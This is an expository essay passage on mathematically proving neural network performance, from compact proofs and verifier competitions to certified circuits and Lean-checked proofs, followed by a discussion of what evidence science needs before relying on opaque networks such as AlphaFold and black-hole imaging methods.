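A mathematical proof can sometimes use a network's internals to establish that it performs well, provided that somebody can define a bad output exactly. The proof starts from the network's actual weights and shows that no input in a stated set can lead to a bad output, including inputs nobody has tried. A test of the X-ray network covers only the images somebody ran, and an explanation of the network doesn't show how well its method works.

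### Bounding every output

Take a network with two inputs and two units. If ReLU stands for the step that replaces a negative total with zero, the output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Suppose *x*₁ lies between 1 and 2, *x*₂ lies between 0 and 1, and a negative output would be dangerous. There are infinitely many pairs of inputs, so nobody can test them all.

The simplest proof method, interval bounds, finds the lowest and highest values of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct, but they don't rule out a negative output.

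The bounds are loose because they combine values that can't occur together. The first unit equals 1 only when *x*₁ is 1, and the second equals 2 only when *x*₁ is 2. Somebody who looks at both units will notice that neither total is ever negative, so ReLU never changes anything and we can leave it out:

*y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂

The output therefore lies between 0 and 2 and is never negative.

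We could also tighten the bounds by cutting the range of *x*₁ into *n* equal pieces and calculating interval bounds for each. The output then lies between −1/*n* and 2 + 1/*n*. With 100 pieces, the bounds are −0.01 and 2.01, so we do a hundred times as much work and still can't rule out a negative output. This method is also infeasible with many inputs. An X-ray has 50,176 brightness values, and halving the range of each would make 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ pieces.

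Programs called verifiers can find this cancellation of *x*₁ automatically by storing a formula for each unit instead of just two numbers. This requires transparency, because a verifier needs the network's weights, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Human understanding could still help if it made proofs shorter or guarantees stronger.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

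The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. A transformer uses *attention*, a calculation that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied whatever they attended to. In the sequence 10, 60, 25, 58, the 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 58, and the other two get almost none.

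They then looked for a guaranteed minimum *b* such that

average of *f*(*l*, *M*(*t*)) ≥ *b*

where *t* is a sequence, *M*(*t*) is the network's answer and *l* is the right answer. The score *f* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and the average runs over all sequences, each equally likely.

They compared 102 ways of proving such a minimum. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which amounts to a proof because there are no other possible inputs. The "cubic" proof uses part of the explanation. Roughly, if the network finds the maximum when the smaller numbers are all 10s, and also when they are all 20s, it will find it when they are a mixture of the two. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The other 100 strategies, called "sub-cubic", avoid even that check by relying on more of the explanation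 and replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations.

| Proof | Calculations, roughly | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder approximations | 2 to 4 million | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. The cubic proof was a good tradeoff, since it took about four million times fewer calculations than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. It still allows for about 787,000 wrong sequences, although the networks actually got about 13,000 wrong. The refinement that doubled the sub-cubic guarantee addresses the same problem as the two-unit example, where a loose bound lets one variable take two values at once.

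A proof of this kind must hold even if the parts of the network that the explanation omits take the most harmful values they could. Researchers who test an explanation in other ways often just switch those parts off. If engineers overlooked the units that detect the "P" on portable X-rays, the proof would give them a weak guarantee, whereas ordinary inspection could falsely reassure them. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee was tighter for networks that the simplified explanation fitted more closely, even among proofs of the same length. They suggest using this tightness to grade how faithful an explanation is.

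The guarantees were poor for practical purposes. Testing one of these networks on 3,000 random sequences would show that it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, with little chance that the sample was misleading. A proof would be more useful for failures too rare to appear in a sample, but its bound would have to be far tighter than 70 or even 95 per cent.

### Errors that might add up

The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. In the network's attention calculation, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, and the rest looks like noise. The noise does little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way it could combine. A hundred errors that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 because most cancel, but without an argument that they cancel, a proof must allow for a total of 100.

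When Gross and colleagues approximated each step of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise doesn't build up. Arguments about what typically happens could replace worst-case proofs, but they would lack some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

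Later work has extended the method but has not removed this obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations, with a tight bound as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

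Until then, somebody had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity in many layers with a single set of features. Let ε be the largest possible gap between the description and the real network. From one layer to the next,

new ε ≤ *K* × old ε + δ

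where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the error that the description adds there. If *K* is 2 and δ is 0.01 in every layer, the limit on the gap grows from 0.01 after one layer to 10.23 after ten. For a network whose score is always between 0 and 1, that limit says nothing.

The researchers worked with a language model of 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds for single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. They call the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models". Much of the error arises where several features affect the same unit. When they trained the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each unit, the dominant features alone preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the crosscoder's description easier to use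 in a proof, but it doesn't yet guarantee anything about the model.

### What verifiers can handle

Automatic verifiers have got further, mostly by proving narrower claims. Their developers compare them every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which compared the tools' speed and how well they scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, which had 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs. The tool has to prove that the outputs always follow the rule or find an input that breaks it, often within a couple of minutes.

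| Type of rule | Example | Parameters in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A controller keeps a simulated drone stable from a range of starting states | 275 |
| If-then | For a given range of aircraft positions and speeds, the network gives suitable advice about turning | 13,000 |
| Monotonicity | A larger input never gives a smaller estimate | 33,000 to 37 million |
| Local robustness | Slight changes to a picture don't change its label | up to 138 million |

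α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2025, combines formulas for the units with a method called branch and bound. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a unit's total is negative or positive, and bounds each case separately.

The field's progress is visible in the aircraft networks, which have 300 units each and advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts to check the networks against their ten rules took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

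The largest network, with 138 million parameters, is bigger than the X-ray network, but the tools can't necessarily prove every rule about it. Some of the problems set for it involve changing only a single pixel. The type of network matters as well as the size. One benchmark contains two transformers that classify small pictures, and its designers had to cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible. They label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. Large language models are also transformers, and have billions of parameters.

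Local robustness is the most common kind of rule for images. For an X-ray *x* that the network flags, the company would try to prove that

score(*x*′) > 0.5 for every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most ε

If ε is 1/255, each pixel can become one shade lighter or darker on a scale of 256. The proof would cover infinitely many images, but all of them would look the same to a radiologist. A different patient's X-ray would be far outside the set. The company couldn't prove the rule for all possible X-rays, because any network that flags some images and not others has borderline cases.

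A proof that a network is robust also doesn't show that its answers are correct. If the company proved the matching rule for the 40 collapsed lungs that the network missed, it would show that the network misses them in every slightly altered copy too.

The verifiers are programs and can have bugs. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists entirely of false rules whose exceptions are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof has probably made a mistake. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and gives 10 for a right one.

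### Tasks without a definition of the right answer

A more basic problem would remain even with faster verifiers, because the guarantee that Gross and colleagues proved depends on *l*, the right answer for each input. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, one line of code can compute *l*. But nobody can write a formula that takes 50,176 brightness values and returns whether the lung has collapsed, which is why the company needs the network.

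The guarantee also depends on how likely each input is. Gross and colleagues could stipulate that all sequences are equally likely, but nobody has an exact description of next year's patients' X-rays. So even with unlimited computing power, the company couldn't prove that its network will find 92 per cent of those patients' collapsed lungs, because it couldn't state the claim in mathematical terms.

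Researchers often prove a substitute for the property they care about. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small networks that classify sentences, including questions to medical chatbots that might lead to harmful advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers generate rephrasings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. Verification tools then try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and many points inside may not correspond to any sentence.

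Another benchmark concerns distribution shift. A second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tools try to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. The proof can't establish whether the generated images resemble real slanted handwriting.

Some partial rules are still worth proving. The X-ray company could try to show, for each of its 5,000 test images, that nothing printed in the corner could change whether the network flags it. This would rule out the "P" shortcut on those images, which an inspection that failed to find the shortcut would not do. The proof is easier if the software blanks out the corner before the image reaches the network, because the letter then can't affect any score.

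### Why ordinary software is easier

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem, and two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had also led the work on compact proofs. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

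EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs, which call software libraries, will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a particular type of chip, a model of how the Linux operating system behaves and a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.

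These proofs were feasible even though there are far more possible inputs than in the task with four numbers. One reason is that programmers write code with a structure that a proof can follow. For example, a program may check that a list has at least ten entries before it reads the tenth. Training doesn't put steps like that into a network's weights.

The other reason is that the specification already existed. The libraries are part of a Google project that runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they fail, and Anthropic turned the expected results of those tests into properties to prove. Not crashing means much the same thing for almost any program, so nobody had to define what each library is for. This also means that a library could satisfy these properties and still produce the wrong output, such as displaying every photograph upside down.

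The X-ray company could use such proofs to rule out some faults in the software around its network, such as the kind of number-storage fault that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket. But the proofs would still hold if the network missed half of all collapsed lungs.

Readers can trust Claude's proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program checked them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its model of the program and its specification. They work for a verification company, and think the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove rather than writing the proof. For neural networks, easier proof-writing may help with loose bounds, but it can't supply the definitions a specification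 needs, such as what counts as a collapsed lung.

### Guarantees about explanations

Several papers from 2026 prove claims about explanations of networks rather than about how well the networks perform. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a transformer's attention from a single input to a range of similar ones. Both approaches can make an explanation more trustworthy, but a circuit that provably agrees with the network also reproduces the network's mistakes.

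A proof of agreement could still help prove quality. If a small circuit agrees with the X-ray network on a set of images, any rule proved about the circuit's outputs on those images also holds for the network, and the circuit may be much easier to verify. So far this is practical only for small networks.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness. Researchers find a circuit by studying a set of examples, such as pictures of crocodiles, and may find a different circuit if they change a few of the pictures. Anani and colleagues therefore repeat the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every picture with probability *p*. They keep a unit only if they can be confident that the search would select it in more than a share *τ* of such trials. With 99.9 per cent confidence, no unit they keep would drop out if somebody added, removed or replaced up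 to *r* pictures, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

The usual settings for pictures are *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, which give 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. Larger sets of examples allow the guarantee to cover more changes, up to 59.

The guarantee covers which units belong to the circuit, not how accurate the circuit is. Anani and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on a standard set of photographs. They report that certified circuits identified 95 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 83 per cent for uncertified circuits and 78 per cent for the whole network. However, they scored each circuit only on pictures of the thing it was supposed to recognise, so the scores don't reflect how often it would mistake other things for that thing.

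The researchers found that certification often removes units that respond to irrelevant details, such as the wrist in pictures of watches, but it can do this only when the search selects those units inconsistently. Suppose the X-ray engineers look for the collapsed-lung circuit using 100 X-rays, 90 of which have a "P" in the corner. Replacing any one of them leaves at least 89 with the letter, so the search would probably keep selecting the units that detect it. The certified circuit would then include the shortcut, with a guarantee that it will stay there.

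## What science requires before a network's output counts as a result

Scientists rarely have a mathematical proof that a network performs well, yet many publish results that depend on a network. The evidence they need instead depends on how they use it. Suppose medical researchers use the X-ray network in four ways. First, they notice that it gives high scores to some patients whose lungs collapse only weeks later, and they start a study to look for an early sign. Second, they search a million old X-rays for a rare kind of collapse, and radiologists read every image the network flags. Third, they run it on a hospital's whole archive and publish the share of patients who had a collapsed lung. Finally, they claim that the network shows why lungs collapse.

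| Use of the network | Example | What has to support the result | Whether anyone must understand the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | There may be an early sign of collapse | A separate study | No |
| Producing outputs that people check | These 40 X-rays show the rare kind | The check | No |
| Measuring | 2 per cent of patients had a collapsed lung | Reliability in the conditions of the measurement | Not where independent methods can check it |
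| Explaining | Lungs collapse because of this | Evidence that connects what the network relies on to the lungs | At least which features it relies on |

### Suggesting what to look for

A scientist can get an idea from anywhere, as long as better evidence supports it later. Philosophers of science separate the "context of discovery", in which people arrive at a claim, from the "context of justification", in which they show that it is true. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding in its own right. If the network only helps them decide what to investigate, its opacity does not make their work less rigorous.

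One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of a knot were connected to its algebraic ones, but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 25 per cent, so there was probably a connection to find. They then calculated which measurements the network's accuracy depended on most, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, refined it, and proved that every knot *K* in a large class called hyperbolic knots satisfies

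|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*) × inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a fixed number, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been wrong about most knots.

Duede argues that even if the mathematicians interpreted the network when they worked out which measurements mattered, this only saved them time, because they could have tried different combinations until they found the one that predicted best.

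Duede's other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Its predictions closely followed three known physical quantities that seismologists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress. Seismologists therefore had a reason to revise the theory, but they have to justify the revised theory by its own predictions and its fit with physics. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a formula with two adjustable numbers could match the network, which had more than 13,000. Their result does not undermine the hypothesis about stress, but it suggests that finding it did not require a deep network.

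The argument works only if the later evidence is separate from the data that suggested the idea. If the medical researchers noticed their early sign in 2,000 X-rays and then tested it on the same 2,000, they would count the same coincidences twice. Researchers also need some evidence that a network's suggestions are worth testing, because a poor network can waste a lot of work, for example if only one suggestion in 50 is right and each takes a year to test. Duede thinks an ordinary test score is enough evidence to justify that work.

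### Outputs that somebody checks

In a search for asteroids that Doboszewski and Elder describe, 11,482 volunteers looked through images from the Hubble space telescope and marked 1,488 asteroid trails. Astronomers trained a network on the volunteers' answers and ran it on the full archive. It flagged 2,487 new trails, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third failed the check, which would have been a serious problem if they had been published unchecked. Because the astronomers checked them, the errors only took time to review. The check didn't cover images in which the network found nothing, so it supports the claim that these 1,701 trails are real, but not a claim about how many trails the archive contains.

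Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they came from an unreleased model, so outsiders could not inspect or test it. A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

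About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. If a proof passes this check, readers can accept it without trusting the model that wrote it, as with Claude's proofs about software.

Readers still have to trust the checker and know what it checked. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that only a small part of the system has to be right and that other programs can check the same proofs. Checking with a second program is useful because that small part has had a bug, which Lean's developers reported in August 2026.

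A person needs to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Nobody could prove it, but if an error made a statement too easy, the proof would still go through.

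A correct proof may also cover less than the paper does. Xena reports that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" on the first page could easily assume it did.

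Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the objects in the theorem, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions. Somebody also has to run the check, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. But these are ordinary tasks with definite answers, and none requires understanding the model.

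### Readings from an instrument

When researchers use a network to measure something, they don't check every output, just as they don't check every reading of a thermometer. The outputs go straight into the result, so researchers need to know how reliable the network is.

Suppose the medical researchers want to know what share *v* of the patients in an archive had a collapsed lung. In the company's test, the network flagged 92 per cent of collapsed lungs and 5 per cent of the other X-rays. If that also holds for the archive,

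share flagged = 0.92*v* + 0.05(1 − *v*), so *v* = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.87

If the network flags 6.74 per cent of the archive, the researchers should report that 2 per cent of patients had a collapsed lung. But suppose that, because the archive contains images from older machines, the network wrongly flags 6 per cent of healthy patients instead of 5. It would then flag 7.72 per cent of the X-rays, and the formula would give 3.1 per cent, so an error of one percentage point in the calibration would inflate the result by more than half.

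Scientists usually have a reason to expect an ordinary instrument's calibration to hold. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, divides instruments into two kinds. A thermometer depends on a physical process, the expansion of mercury, which works the same way wherever the conditions are right. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes for the same reason, although they didn't know how lenses magnify. A computer simulation depends on mathematical principles that people chose and can defend, even if nobody can follow every step. Duede argues that a trained network has neither advantage, because no law of nature connects its output to the world and nobody knows what principles it follows.

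Duede doesn't think a good score on a test set can supply the missing justification, since networks with equal scores can behave differently in use, and extreme cases missing from the test may be common in the world. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but for reasons philosophers have yet to work out. Duede seems too pessimistic about testing, because scientists can establish a network's limits by experiment, as they did for early telescopes. However, they have less reason than with a telescope to expect a network to behave well between the conditions they tried.

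### Pictures of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder set out what could justify relying on an opaque instrument, using the case of the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world so that they act like one dish the size of the Earth. Because the telescopes cover only a few points of that dish, many different images fit the data equally well, and imaging programs have to add assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth. The official images so far have not used machine learning, but a fast network would help a great deal because the team has trouble keeping up. An image from observations made in 2018 appeared in 2024, and a planned extension would raise the observing time from about a week a year to three months.

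Their framework has four conditions. In every case, the training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must keep track of the biases their choices may introduce. For observations of a familiar kind, researchers must also have tested the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. For observations of a new kind, the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

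A model trained on too narrow a range of data can fail on other data. In cosmology, researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains, and it could do this to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But a model trained on one set of simulations failed on another, and nobody could easily tell what it had learned.

The Event Horizon Telescope team used agreement between methods to judge which features of its images to trust. It made each image with several programs that use different assumptions. Nearly all of them produced a ring, so the team trusts the ring. The bright spots on the ring moved when the program or its settings changed, so the team treats their positions as artefacts.

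Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little reason to demand interpretable methods where the conditions hold. If a network began to distort the ring, comparing its output with that of the older programs would reveal the distortion, even if no one could explain it. Once researchers have shown that the methods agree, they may not need to repeat every comparison, as long as they can make one when something surprising turns up. Doboszewski and Elder would still regard a discovery based mainly on machine learning as unreliable without independent evidence. They also point out that astronomy is an easy case in one respect, because a wrong picture of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. They accept that courts have good reasons to prefer interpretable models.

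The opacity that worries the astronomers is in the physics simulations they use to interpret the images. The team compared its simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. The physics may be incomplete, or somebody may have measured or applied one of the eleven facts incorrectly. The astronomers can't tell which, so they don't know what to fix. Independent checks revealed the error, but only a better understanding of the simulations would help to correct it.

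Methods that learn from these simulations have the same problem. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that is easier to follow than a deep network, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and produced an image of another black hole, M87\*, that was about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve and comes from patterns in the simulations. Doboszewski and Elder don't consider conclusions from that detail reliable, because no other method can check the detail. Where PRIMO's image agrees with the earlier one, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations used a black hole mass that came partly from the same data.

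### AlphaFold's blind tests and confidence scores

AlphaFold, a network developed by DeepMind, is the best-known scientific instrument of this kind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Duede names protein folding as a case in which scientists treat a network's outputs as findings, so the network's opacity blocks the scrutiny that findings need. But biologists have two other reasons to believe many of the predictions.

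One is a blind test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Nobody can train on the answers or choose the best of many versions after seeing the results. A common score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

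where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 80, 92, 97 and 99 would score 92. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and many biologists regard anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

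The other reason is that AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy. For each amino acid, it gives a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well the distances to neighbouring atoms will match a measurement. John Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the truth for 10,795 protein chains in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). On average,

actual score ≈ 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

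so a chain with a predicted score of 90 would typically get about 89. Individual chains varied considerably, with a correlation of 0.76. A biologist can use the parts of a prediction that score above 90 and ignore those below 50, many of which have no fixed shape anyway. The X-ray network would be more useful to the medical researchers if its scores were as well calibrated on their archive.

The score for each amino acid doesn't indicate whether the network has placed two distant parts of a protein correctly relative to each other, so AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for that. The blind tests are also limited to proteins that somebody managed to measure. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with laboratory data in 2023. Many matched very closely, but some differed in both local detail and overall arrangement, even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were high.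 The researchers recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. That is good advice for a drug designer who needs the exact position of a few atoms, but a biologist who only wants to know the general shape of a protein can often treat a high-scoring prediction as a measurement.

### Explaining the phenomenon

AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without showing why the protein folds that way. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to an explanation is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many philosophers have assumed instead that the obstacle is the model's opacity.

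Sullivan argues that knowing how a model works is not enough to explain anything outside it. The argument starts from a completely transparent model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people of two groups live on a grid like a chessboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The groups end up largely separate even when everyone would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. But as *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) puts Sullivan's point, the model shows only how segregation *could* arise. To explain why a real city is segregated, somebody has to show that people there move for such reasons, and that the cause isn't, for instance, landlords who turn one group away.

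Sullivan also holds that complete knowledge of a network's workings isn't necessary. Suppose engineers can establish only that the X-ray network relies on the thin line at the lung's edge. Medicine explains how leaked air produces that line, so a radiologist can understand why the network flags these patients' X-rays without knowing what any layer does. No such evidence connects the curve of a lip to crime, and a full account of the layers in the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals would not supply any.

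Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that our poor understanding of networks limits what we can understand with them. They think Sullivan's claim fails if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it. Suppose a network accurately predicts whose lungs will collapse within a year, and later studies confirm that it responds to something real in the images. If nobody can identify what that is, a doctor still can't explain why one patient is at risk and another isn't. The X-ray example avoids this objection only because the engineers had already identified the line. The two sides may be closer than they seem, since Sullivan's position is most convincing when people know at least the main features that a network uses.

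Philosophers also disagree about what sort of model a network is. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares networks to highly simplified models like Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, compares them to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. A tide table, for example, can be accurate to the minute without mentioning the Moon. If networks are like that, more evidence that they fit the world would improve the prediction but not provide the cause. Scientists may have to get the explanation elsewhere. Doboszewski and Elder cite Helen Meskhidze's work on cosmologists who do this by using networks alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics.

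How much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that higher stakes call for stronger evidence linking the model to the world and more transparency about the model. An astronomer and a cancer researcher with equally opaque networks may therefore need different amounts of evidence and transparency. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, warns against asking for too much, because scientists can be wrong whenever they generalise from evidence, with or without a machine. Demanding full transparency from a network before trusting it might hold it to a stricter standard than any other method in science.

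### How transparency exposes leaked data

Even where nobody needs to understand a network, other scientists need the data and code to find out whether its test was fair.

The most common fault of this kind is *data leakage*, in which information that wouldn't be available in real use gets into the training or the choice of a model. One form is overlap between training and test sets, which inflated the X-ray network's detection rate. A form that is harder to notice is using the test data to choose which measurements the model will use. In the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman imagine 50 patients in two equal groups, with 5,000 measurements of each patient that are pure noise, so no method can tell the groups apart better than chance. A researcher picks the 100 measurements that best match the groups across all 50 patients,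 then divides the patients into training and test sets. In their simulations, the apparent error rate was 3 per cent, although the true rate was 50 per cent, because the test patients' data had already been used to choose the measurements.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression. In some of these, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. They needed the papers' data and code to discover this, because the published descriptions looked sound.

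A model can also use a variable that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of predicting high blood pressure from data that include whether the patient takes drugs for it. The sepsis model that took antibiotic orders as an input had a similar weakness.

Their running list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields, though it counts only errors that somebody looked for and found. Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately introduced several kinds of leakage into studies that predict people's traits from brain scans, and reported in 2024 that some barely affected the results. But choosing measurements with the test data, or letting the same person appear in both the training and test sets, inflated the results drastically, especially in small studies. The same year, Judith Bernett and colleagues studied networks that seemed to predict very accurately which proteins bind to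 each other. The networks did about as well as guessing once similar proteins no longer appeared in both sets.

Blind tests and interpretability do not make this work unnecessary. A blind test would have caught most of these errors, but few fields have anything like CASP. An explanation might reveal that a model relies on a suspicious variable, as it could in the blood-pressure case, but it would not reveal that researchers had used the test patients' data to choose the variables.

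### What scientists are asked to report

Reporting standards now cover the facts needed for such checks. Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers from several disciplines published a general checklist, REFORMS, in 2024. Its 32 questions cover a whole study, from its goal to the populations its conclusions apply to. To answer the questions on leakage, researchers must explain how they kept the training and test data separate and why each input is legitimate. In the same year, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for medical prediction models that applies equally to regression formulas and neural networks. Researchers who follow it report whether others can obtain the data and code, and describe the model in enough detail for outsiders to test it on new patients.

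Both checklists are about transparency and evidence of reliability, and neither requires that anyone be able to explain how a network reaches its outputs. This fits how scientists use networks to measure and predict, but an author could meet every item and still have no grounds for a claim about causes.

A completed checklist only records what researchers say they did, and journals don't always require the material needed to verify it. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the program's code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because they couldn't test the paper's claims on proteins they chose themselves. Google DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later.

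## Laws that require disclosure or reasons

Scientists can often use a network's output without knowing how the network produced it. Laws about credit, hiring and similar decisions sometimes require disclosure or reasons, however accurate the network is.

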